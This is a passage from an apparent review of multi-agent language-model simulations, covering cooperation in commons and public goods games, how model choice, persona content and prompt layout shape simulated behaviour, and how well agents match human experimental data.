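Piatti and colleagues added two scenarios with the same mathematics, a pasture and a river that factories pollute, and ran each five times per model. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, meaning the share of runs that lasted all 12 months, at 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never lasted the full year in any run, and most of them typically exhausted the resource in the first month. Each agent then got about 20 units, compared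 with the 120 it could have had from a well-managed resource.

Discussion helped the agents conserve the resource. When the researchers removed it for the four models with survival rates above 10%, overuse rose by 22% (the paper's introduction gives 21%). When models chose a catch in isolation, none picked a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time, so much of the agents' restraint probably came from limits they had agreed on in conversation. The agreements were not very robust. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

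The other remedy was universalization, the practice in moral philosophy of asking "What if everybody does that?" Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and average survival rose by four months. The moral question may not explain the whole increase, because the sentence also stated the sustainable amount, so agents that could not work it out no longer had to. The researchers did not test the two separately.

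Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated only the fishery scenario, three times per model, in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, and the same models passed and failed as before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted 12 months in every run. This does not contradict the original 53.3%, which also covers the other two scenarios, where the models did worse. The added sentence again helped weaker models survive longer, by 10 months for Llama 3 8B and 11 for GPT-3.5, but it did not help two Llama 2 models.

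In one extension, the shared resource was rubbish piling up in a house, and agents had to give something up to remove it. The mathematics was the same, but most of the models that had depleted the lake within two months now lasted the full year. Their agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did with the fish. Curvo and colleagues suggest that models have absorbed the human habit of sharing out chores. Whatever the reason, an inability to cooperate or do the arithmetic can't fully explain a model's failure at the lake.

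Some groups mixed agents running different models. A GPT-4o-mini agent usually overfished in the first month, before the others could object, and cut back after they had talked to it. A group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents always survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the group survived in one run out of three, because the first catch had already done too much damage. A group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four GPT-4-turbo agents never survived, so stronger models do not always make up for a weaker one's overfishing.

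### Free riders and one-shot games

In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and others reported that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, did worse than other models in public goods games where agents could pay to punish one another. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), the reasoning models avoided paying for punishment and free-rode more, and both the groups and their members earned less. GovSim's failures had suggested that reasoning models would do better, because those failures looked like failures to think ahead.

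Tewolde and colleagues found that frequent defection is no longer confined to reasoning models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o on four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In single-round games, the five recent models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in roughly 80% of cases. But the prompts told every agent to maximise its own points, and defection does that in a one-shot dilemma. The result is therefore good evidence that recent models understand and follow such an instruction, but it gives little indication of what they would do without one.

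The main purpose of the benchmark was to find rules that make cooperation pay even for selfish agents:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. The expected length is then five rounds. Against a partner who never forgives, an agent that defects at once can expect 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while one that keeps cooperating can expect 5 × 2 = 10.
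- Under reputation, partners change every round but see one another's records.
- A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the choice to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating to such a mediator is never worse than defecting.
- A contract moves points between players depending on what they do. If a defector must pay a cooperator 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player chooses.

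The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% is what the players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more took up a growing share of the population.

| Rule added to the game | All models equally common | After selection |
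|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the partner's earlier partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, the partner's own record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best in a mixed population, but repetition did equally well under selection. Repetition is the most encouraging of the three because it requires no enforcement. More information about reputations made results slightly worse. The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one pairing.

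### Giving the same whatever the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), agents contributed to a shared pool even when it was pointless. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units in the pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a known probability p.

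If every player gives a fair share of 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each can expect to keep (1 − p) × 40 units at a risk of p, which is 36 units at a risk of 10% and 4 at 90%. These amounts are equal at a risk of 50%, so a group that cares about average winnings should give nothing below that point and a fair share above it. Above 50%, the game is partly one of coordination, because a player would rather give a share than see the target missed. In a human experiment with the same rules, half the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

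The researchers filled all six seats with copies of one model. The table gives the average number of units each agent contributed over the game, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a prompt stating that the agent cared only about its own final cash payoff.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, no risk | Ordinary prompt, 10% and 90% risk averaged | Own payoff stated, no risk | Own payoff stated, 10% risk | Own payoff stated, 90% risk |
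|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Extreme caution could explain paying 20 units to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything, but neither caution nor kindness explains paying when there is no risk, because the payment helps nobody. Three of the models could usually identify the better-paying strategy at each positive risk level, yet their contributions barely changed with the risk. Huynh and colleagues conclude that a group of cooperative agents may be following a fixed habit, such as splitting the target equally, instead of responding to the stakes.

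The stated goal also helps explain the difference between these results and the defection in *CoopEval*. Most models gave a fair share when they had no goal, but with a goal similar to *CoopEval*'s, most of them stopped giving when it was useless. The remaining difference may come from the different games or models.

An agent with a fixed habit can make a mixed group fail. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left its groups just short of the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

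### Power, numbers and laws

All these agents have equal rights, but users of real fisheries and forests often do not. Borah gave four agents a pool of 120 dollars that doubled after every round, and then gave one of them a special role. The game resembled GovSim without the conversation. In one version, the agent is a boss, who acts last and sees what the others took. In another, it is a king, who also acts last and may take everything that is left. In a further version, the king tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

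Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. GPT-5 kept the pool alive in every run with equal agents and with a boss, but in none with a king. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash survived every run under an honest king. The weaker models failed despite understanding the problem. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose a sustainable amount in every question of a separate test, but as king it let the pool collapse within a round or two. The set-up copies an experiment with 280 people. GPT-4o's behaviour as king matched the human results most closely, but the people played one round and the agents played up to twelve.

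Group size is another difficulty. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reached groups of 256 by querying a model only before play begins. The model is told to be either collective or selfish, writes a strategy in words, and translates it into a program. The players are therefore closer to the rule-following agents of older agent-based models than to agents that query a language model every turn. One advantage is that anyone can read their rules.

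The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. Zero stands for the worst possible total earnings and 100% for the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish instructions. Part of this result follows from the payoffs in the games, regardless of which model writes the strategies. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, the group doubles each unit given and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. A contributor therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group, although the benefit of everyone giving is the same. Willis and colleagues add that a small group is more likely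 to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

Agents can try to solve such problems by making rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies five agents at the GovSim lake who write laws as short programs, test them and vote. Each agent needs 7 units a round to stay in the game. A lake of 100 units can sustain a harvest of 50, which is more than the 35 they need in total. At that size, law-making raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the study's six comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

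Agents often proposed expelling a member, which could have saved the rest, but then voted the proposal down. In a controlled test, a law received 8% of votes when its preview named the agent it would expel and 55% when the expulsion lay in the future. A stocked treasury removed most of the need to expel anyone and raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5%.

As with the naming game, models may be repeating what they have read about these games. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves the payoffs out of the instructions, so agents have to learn the effects of overharvesting from experience and from one another.

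### People give less over time

Many of these studies measure how well agents cooperate, not how closely they resemble people. Teo compared how Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes played ten-round public goods games with the choices of 96 people. The people began by giving about half their tokens and gave less as the rounds passed, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size.

The models did not give less in a round they knew was the last, when a selfish player has no future cooperation left to protect. They cooperated more, however, when the game had no fixed end. Teo's explanation is that a model recalls how much people cooperate in a given type of game and sticks to that level, without working through the particular game. The evidence comes from a single, fairly old family of models. Qwen3-235B, from a later generation of the same family, reliably stopped contributing in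 the last round of the collective-risk game.

### A human experiment replayed by agents

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with people, replaying a large human experiment on a network. In each round, participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma with all their neighbours, making one choice that applied to all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. A player with four neighbours, two of whom cooperated, therefore earned 14 by cooperating and 20 by defecting. If no neighbours cooperated, both choices earned nothing, which makes the dilemma slightly milder than the standard one.

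The agents took the same positions in the same two networks. One was a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Each agent's prompt contained its neighbours' previous choices and payoffs. The options were called GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder for a model to recognise. In a control condition, the links changed every round in the same sequence as in the human experiment.

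The researchers first ran nine open models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families on the lattice. The models produced very different levels of cooperation, and even two variants of Llama 3.1 with altered alignment training behaved differently from their originals. Llama 4 Scout came closest to the human curve, so they used it for the rest of the study.

The simulation matched the human averages fairly well. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. The two fixed networks ended up with similar levels of cooperation. This was also the main finding of the human experiment, because theory had predicted more cooperation in uneven networks. The simulated curves followed the general trend better than the changes from round to round.

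The results are different at the level of individual players. The researchers calculated the share of rounds in which each player cooperated. The table gives the mean of these shares and their standard deviation, which measures how much players differ from one another.

| Network | People: mean | Agents: mean | People: standard deviation | Agents: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
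| Uneven, fixed | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing links | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven, changing links | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

If cooperation rates on the fixed lattice followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people would have cooperated in 20% to 54% of rounds, and two-thirds of the agents in 22% to 36%. The human group included committed cooperators and committed defectors, while most agents cooperated at similar, moderate rates. The agents differed almost as much as people did only in the fixed uneven network, perhaps because having 2 neighbours or 16 put them in different situations. Randomly varying the temperature setting and using three different personas made no real difference, unlike in the experiment where changing only a persona's layout changed a model's cooperation rate.

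Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the agents with imaginary players who toss a weighted coin each round and cooperate at the human average rate. The coin-tossers' distribution of individual shares was closer to the human one on the lattice with changing links and on the fixed uneven network, while the agents' was closer on the uneven network with changing links. The coin-tossers had the advantage of being given the correct average, but a model of human behaviour should still outperform them more clearly than this.

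The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. In the human data, a player's chance of cooperating varied roughly linearly with the number of cooperating neighbours, with separate lines for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. The agents' reactions were often steeper and not reliably linear. On the lattice, agents that had just defected reacted in the opposite direction from people. The typical error in the chance of cooperating there was 24 percentage points after a defection and 40 after a cooperative choice. Using these agents to predict what would happen if a few players always cooperated would mean relying on these inaccurate reactions to neighbours.

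Some of the human participants may have chosen at random, so the researchers tried replacing 20% of the agents with players who chose randomly. This made the lattice curve follow the rises and falls in the human data more closely and cut the error after a cooperative choice from 40 points to about 26. On the fixed uneven network, it made the distribution of individual shares slightly less like the human one. Noise is one thing the agents lack, but adding it did not make them respond to others as humans do.

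### Choosing the model that fits

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 from nine models because it matched the human lattice data, so some of the agreement they reported comes from that choice. If the nine models' average cooperation rates had been scattered at random between 0 and 100%, the closest would have landed, on average, about 5 points from the human 37%. Llama 4 was 8 points away. A falling curve that levels off is harder to match by chance than an average, so the match has some value. But the other eight models fitted worse, and the match is weak evidence that language models in general cooperate as people do.

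The uneven network and the two conditions with changing links are a fairer test, since they played no part in the choice. The averages there were off by 9, 5 and 4 points, about as close as on the lattice. These conditions still come from the same human experiment, with the same payoffs and instructions, so they can't show whether Llama 4 would match people in a different dilemma. The share of random players had a similar problem, because the researchers chose 20% after comparing several values with the human curves.

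The researchers chose the most human-looking of nine candidate models, which can only make the match with people look better, so the mismatches are more believable than the matches. The chosen model's agents still varied too little and reacted to their neighbours in the wrong way. But the researchers chose it for how closely its average matched people's, and a model with a worse average might have had more human-like variety. They checked this for only one other model, Qwen3 32B, whose agents were also more alike than people.

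## The underlying model and the personality

In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' game, nine models cooperated at very different rates, while three different personas hardly changed Llama 4's behaviour. This suggests that a simulated group's behaviour depends mostly on the model and little on the personality, but three personas are very few, and in other experiments a small change to the persona changed how a whole group behaved. Every simulated person combines a persona with a particular model, so researchers can only separate their effects by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

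### How an agent gets its personality

The simplest way to give an agent a personality is a demographic persona. In some of their runs, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues described an agent by four facts, for example that he was white, male, aged 45 to 54 and living in New Jersey. Such facts may have little effect, as Pohl and colleagues found in their test of belief updates.

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* gives each agent a Big Five persona by drawing five numbers between 0 and 1, one for each trait, and turning each number into a description on a nine-step scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". This lets the researcher set both the average level of a trait in the population and how much agents differ in it.

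When a persona is written as a life story, the model has to infer the character's traits. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, described 20 Portuguese characters in a few sentences each. One is a Lisbon car salesman who lives on commission and is friendly but always thinking of his own gain. Another is a mechanic who distrusts smooth talkers because business partners once cheated him. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, instead showed the model a character's own words, using the name, short biography and up to five earlier posts of a real Moltbook agent. Their characters therefore imitate AI agents rather than people.

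Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on chosen examples, which puts the personality into the model itself. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues grouped social media users into 25 clusters based on what they wrote, liked and reposted, then trained an add-on, a small set of extra weights, for each cluster. The 25 personalities can therefore share one copy of the underlying model.

An agent can fail to take on the personality in its prompt without anybody noticing, so *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* first gave its agents a 120-item personality questionnaire. In the main model, the intended and measured traits had an average correlation of 0.93. The paper treats this as weak evidence, because an agent told that it is highly extraverted can use that description to answer questions about extraversion. The check still excluded two of six models. With Llama 3.2 3B, the agents' measured agreeableness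 followed almost the intended order, but the most and least agreeable agents differed by only 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and changing the personalities barely altered how the simulated societies behaved.

### Seven settings and 595 runs

To find out which design choices matter most, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues varied seven on their simulated platform:

- the number of agents, from 64 to 4,096
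- the underlying model, which was Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B or Minitaur, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments
- the type of network, random or scale-free
- whether the network starts with homophily
- whether agents see their own earlier survey answers
- whether a biased news account occupies the best-connected position
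- the proportions in which the 25 fine-tuned personalities appear

These choices allow 1,024 combinations, and the researchers picked the settings for each run at random. In each run, the agents repeatedly answered the same two-option question, such as whether it should be legal to train AI on copyrighted material.

The researchers compared the settings by eta squared (η²), the share of the variance in an outcome that goes with one setting:

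η² = variation between the group averages / total variation between runs

Suppose two runs with model A lower consensus by 12 and 8 points, and two runs with model B lower it by 4 and 0 points. The average change is −6, and the four runs' squared distances from that average add up to 36 + 4 + 4 + 36 = 80. If every run had equalled its own model's average, −10 or −2, the squared distances would add up to 4 × 16 = 64. The model's share of the variation is therefore 64/80, or 0.8. A setting that makes no difference has a share near zero.

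| Outcome | Largest share | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Agents changing their answer between surveys | Number of agents, 0.230 | Model, 0.200 |
| Change in consensus over the run | Model, 0.090 | Seeing own survey answers, 0.028 |
| How easily a classifier spots the text as AI-written | Model, 0.266 | Seeing own survey answers, 0.264 |
| Change in assortativity | Homophily at the start, 0.088 | Number of agents, 0.037 |

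Consensus is the share of agents who give the most popular answer. Assortativity measures how much more often linked agents agree than they would by chance.

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most. The table supports this for consensus, though the choice of model explains only 9% of the variance, and the rest comes from other settings, combinations of settings and chance. For detectability, the choice of model mattered only slightly more than whether agents could see their survey answers. Agents that could see them wrote about little else, which made them easier to detect.

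The number of agents ranks first for opinion change, but the researchers think this is a side effect of their survey schedule. With ten agents drawn at each step and a survey every 250 steps, there are 2,500 turns between surveys. That is about 39 turns per agent in a population of 64 but 0.6 in a population of 4,096, so many agents in the larger population have read nothing new by the next survey.

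The models also differed in where they started:

| Model, fine-tuned | Consensus at the start | Average change | Runs in which consensus fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur | 0.86 | −0.095 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | −0.055 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | −0.027 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.73 | +0.025 | 36% |

Models whose agents began with more consensus lost more of it. A group that starts at 86% agreement can fall further than one that starts at 73%, so part of the model's effect may come from its agents' initial opinions rather than from how they influence one another. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. Minitaur and Llama 3.1 8B have the same size and architecture, so the gap between them must come from training.

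The program built homophily into a network by arranging the positions so that linked ones lay close together, then assigning agents to them from one side to the other in order of opinion. This built-in homophily accounted for 0.088 of the change in assortativity, and its effect had the same direction with every model and population size. Neither the type of network nor the proportions of the 25 personalities were ever among the two largest influences on any outcome, so each accounted for 0.028 or less of the change in consensus.

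The news account had no measurable effect on consensus, opinion change or detectability. It posted ready-made items that favoured one of the two answers, but none of these measures shows whether opinions moved towards that answer. If the account strengthened the majority in some runs and weakened it in others, the changes in consensus would cancel out. The rate of opinion change should still have risen, but it did not detectably do so. One account among hundreds or thousands may be too weak a signal.

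Some settings affected models differently, so their effect in one model was a poor guide to their effect in another. Letting agents see their own survey answers reduced the average loss of consensus from 0.107 to 0.004 for Qwen agents but left it at 0.095 for Minitaur agents.

### What fine-tuning added

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues also compared two ways of giving Qwen2.5 7B a personality. They gave the ordinary model demographic personas in 72 runs and used the 25 fine-tuned variants instead in 151 runs.

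| | Demographic personas | Fine-tuned personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Agents changing their answer between surveys | 0.057 | 0.210 |
| Share of those changes that went to the majority's answer | 0.275 | 0.505 |
| Classifier's accuracy in spotting AI text | 0.9999 | 0.953 |

Fine-tuned agents changed their minds nearly four times as often as agents given demographic personas, probably because their opinions differed more at the start. The agents with personas all began with the same answer to two of the three questions, and 91% agreed on the third. These shared answers were presumably the model's own opinions. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that fine-tuned agents are easier to persuade. The comparison also doesn't show which population is more realistic, because there was no human opinion data to check it against. There were real threads for the classifier, which still correctly identified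 95% of the fine-tuned agents' threads.

The order of the options in a question could also matter more than who was answering it. Asked to choose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, the fine-tuned population gave Harris 52% of its votes when Trump was listed first and 85% when she was.

### The same character on different models

In these runs each model had its own 25 add-ons, so changing the model also changed the personalities. Roytburg and Ippolito avoided this by giving each model an equal share of the characters, then repeating the run with the characters reassigned between models. Each simulated network had agents running on two, three or four different models. They did 214 runs in all, using five models with downloadable weights and 20 to 32 billion parameters, and measured the number of comments an agent received per post.

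gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, drew the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it. Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, tended to draw the fewest. In runs that differed only in who played whom, the same character got an average of 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral.

| Models on the network | Explained by model | Explained by persona | Model, on data left out of the fit | Persona, on data left out of the fit |
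|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

A negative share means that the persona predicted the number of comments worse than guessing the average every time.

Roytburg and Ippolito interpret this as the model's influence growing with the number of models. At least part of the growth could instead arise because the larger mixtures more often included both the most popular and the least popular writer, which by itself would raise the share that the model explains. All the four-model runs used the same four models, including these two writers, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral. Of the ten possible trios of the five models, three contain both, and of the ten possible pairs, only one does.

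The ranking of model over persona is also fragile with two models, because the model's share depends heavily on which models are compared. Leaving out every run with GLM-4 cut the model's share to 2.3% and raised the persona's to 13.3%. Leaving out Magistral instead raised the model's share to 25.2%.

The underlying model seems to affect engagement through its writing. Agents could not see which model had written a post, but a simple classifier based on word and letter patterns identified the model 92% of the time. It picked the right persona out of 43 in 33% of cases, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. GLM-4 often wrote that something "resonates deeply", while gpt-oss-20b often used technical phrases such as "audit trail". Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for the posts' style and length, knowing the model barely improved their predictions of engagement. Agents running on the other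 models also preferred gpt-oss-20b's posts for their style.

### Characters who all cooperate

Leon and colleagues' experiment with 20 characters shows the effect of a strong model default. Each character played 15 rounds of split or steal against a "virtual human", an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini with no strategy in its prompt. Each round, the two talked and then chose at the same time. If both split, each earned 3 points. If only one stole, that player earned 5 and the other nothing, and if both stole, each earned 1. Each character ran on each of four small models at two temperatures, for a total of 160 sessions.

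Both players split in about 74% of rounds. On phi4 and Ministral 3B, the characters split in every round of most sessions, although the researchers had designed five of the 20 characters to be self-interested. A persona has little visible effect on a model that cooperates regardless of what its prompt contains. The two Gemma models reacted more to what happened in the game, and their characters stole more often.

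Averaged over the models, the kind and the dutiful characters cooperated most. The "analytical" characters took advantage of their partners most, ahead of the characters designed to be selfish. But the analytical group has only two members, a detached thinker and a student who loves risk, so this result is based on 16 sessions. Leon and colleagues warn that the models' defaults make it hard to isolate the effect of the personas. The Ministral agents often announced their choice at the end of their turn, which may have made it easier for their partners to cooperate.

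### Effects that change direction between models

Personality had much larger effects in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, a study of 991 runs. In each run, 100 agents discussed contested topics such as gun control for 30 rounds on a network with a ranked feed, and privately reported their opinions on a scale from −3 to +3. In the runs with six topics, which all used Llama 3.1 8B, the mix of personalities explained 53% of the differences in how widely opinions spread, and the topic explained 12%.

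This is consistent with the 5.6% that Roytburg and Ippolito found for personas, because a factor's share of variance depends on how widely the researcher varies it. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* varied whole populations from very disagreeable to very agreeable and kept the model fixed, while Roytburg and Ippolito drew their characters from a single website and varied the model. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so neither number shows whether model or personality matters more in general.

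The variety of personalities in the population, which Wang and colleagues had kept roughly constant, had the strongest effects. When agents had almost identical personalities, the variance of their opinions fell by nearly 0.8 from a baseline of about 1.3, and the share of replies to someone on the other side fell from 16.5% to about 4%. The uniform society therefore had less disagreement but was more of an echo chamber. In a more varied population, the variance of opinions was about 0.3 above the baseline.

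A population with traits set from the published averages of 320,128 people who took the personality questionnaire behaved much like the uniform one. It had the fewest replies across the divide of any condition. The respondents were volunteers and don't represent any country, so the result mostly shows that realistic trait scores do not guarantee realistic disagreements.

The effect of openness also depended on agreeableness. In disagreeable societies, raising openness increased the variance of opinions from 0.53 to 1.38. In agreeable ones, the same change reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44. An experiment that varied only openness could therefore show either effect, depending on how agreeable its agents were. The interaction appeared in three of the four models that passed the questionnaire check. The evidence is stronger for the two larger Qwen models than for Llama 3.1 8B, where it depends on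 a few influential data points.

The effects of single traits mostly did not carry over from one model to another. The table shows how the variance of opinions changed from each model's baseline when the population's average on one trait was high or low.

| Population | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | −0.46 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Low agreeableness | −0.21 | +0.37 | −1.53 |
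| High neuroticism | +0.27 | +0.07 | −1.78 |
| High openness | −0.31 | −0.28 | +0.01 |

Across all ten such populations, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B agreed on the direction of the effect in six, when chance alone would give about five. Even the effect of variety disappeared in Qwen2.5 7B. A finding such as "neurotic populations polarize" is therefore established only for the model tested until someone repeats the experiment on others.

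As a control, every society also rated a neutral statement about pizza toppings. In Qwen2.5 14B, societies whose pizza answers varied more tended to give more extreme political answers (a correlation of 0.37), while Llama 3.1 8B showed no such link. Some of the Qwen model's apparent political extremity was probably a general tendency to choose the ends of a scale.

### A paragraph, a list and a table

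Even with the model and the content of the persona fixed, the layout of the text can change the result. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two agents on the same model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in split or steal. Each agent's persona contained instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent, adjust its strategy to gain an advantage and stay competitive. The persona was laid out as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a small table, with 30 runs per condition.

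GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph, 97.0% with the table, and 23.0% with the list. The wording differs slightly between versions. The paragraph begins "You are a strategic participant", and the list makes staying competitive a separate item. That separate item can't explain the drop, because the table has it too and its agents cooperated almost as much as those with the paragraph.

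Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had already reported a 76-point gap from the experiment in May, the figure Downes and colleagues cite. The October paper extends the May paper, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

To see what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one copied the agent's previous move. The table shows how many percentage points the cooperation rate moved when the layout changed, first averaged over the scripted opponents and then for two agents playing each other.

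| Model | Paragraph or list: scripted opponents | Paragraph or list: two agents | Paragraph or table: scripted opponents | Paragraph or table: two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

When the layout changed from a paragraph to a list, interaction enlarged the effect in three models and shrank it in DeepSeek V3.2. When it changed from a paragraph to a table, interaction shrank the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and enlarged it only in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The small difference for DeepSeek V3.2 could be due to chance. Interaction therefore does not reliably magnify small differences, though the paper's title might suggest that it does.

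The payoffs in the May paper help explain the enlargement. Against an opponent that always cooperates, an agent earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 agents with the list earned 1.46 points per round less than those with the table, and those with the table earned 2.00 more than those with the paragraph. A gap of 2.00 is the largest possible, so the paragraph agents must have cooperated in almost every round and the table agents must have defected in almost every round. By the same arithmetic, the list agents defected in about 27% of rounds. Against a copy of themselves, they defected in 77%. A defection gives the partner a reason to defect in return, so occasional defections can grow into a breakdown of cooperation.

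The table agents' behaviour is harder to explain. They defected against the compliant opponent from the first round, yet cooperated 97% of the time with each other. An agent hasn't seen any of its partner's moves before the first round, so those moves can't explain this difference. Something in the prompts for the two settings must differ. In the experiments on memory, for example, the history labels the partner "Opponent" in one setting and "Other agent" in the other. Part of the apparent effect of interaction may be another effect of wording.

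Rewording the game had less effect than changing the persona's layout. When the instructions referred to cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person instead of using the standard terms, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 19 points more, while cooperation changed by nine points or less in the other three models. Persona layout also changed whom agents replied to in Ye and colleagues' simulated social network.

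Ye and colleagues propose treating such sensitivities differently depending on whether the change has a human counterpart. Real groups differ in how much like-minded people associate, so an effect of homophily shows the conditions under which a finding holds. The layout of a persona prompt doesn't correspond to anything in a person's character, so an effect of layout shows that the finding depends on how the researchers built the simulation. Checking a finding on a second model may not reveal this problem. A researcher who compared list and paragraph versions of the persona on DeepSeek V3.2 would have found a difference of 1.3 points and concluded that the layout was harmless.

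## Memory and social networks

Besides the model and the persona, the designer of a simulation chooses each agent's memory and its links to other agents.

### How an agent remembers

Short simulations mostly give agents memory as a full history, a fixed window of recent events or a summary. Suppose an agent has played ten rounds of the trust game with a partner who kept all the money in round 2 and has returned half ever since. A full history includes the betrayal. A window of the last five rounds omits it, so the partner appears completely reliable. A summary may or may not include it, depending on whether the model that wrote the summary left out a single bad round.

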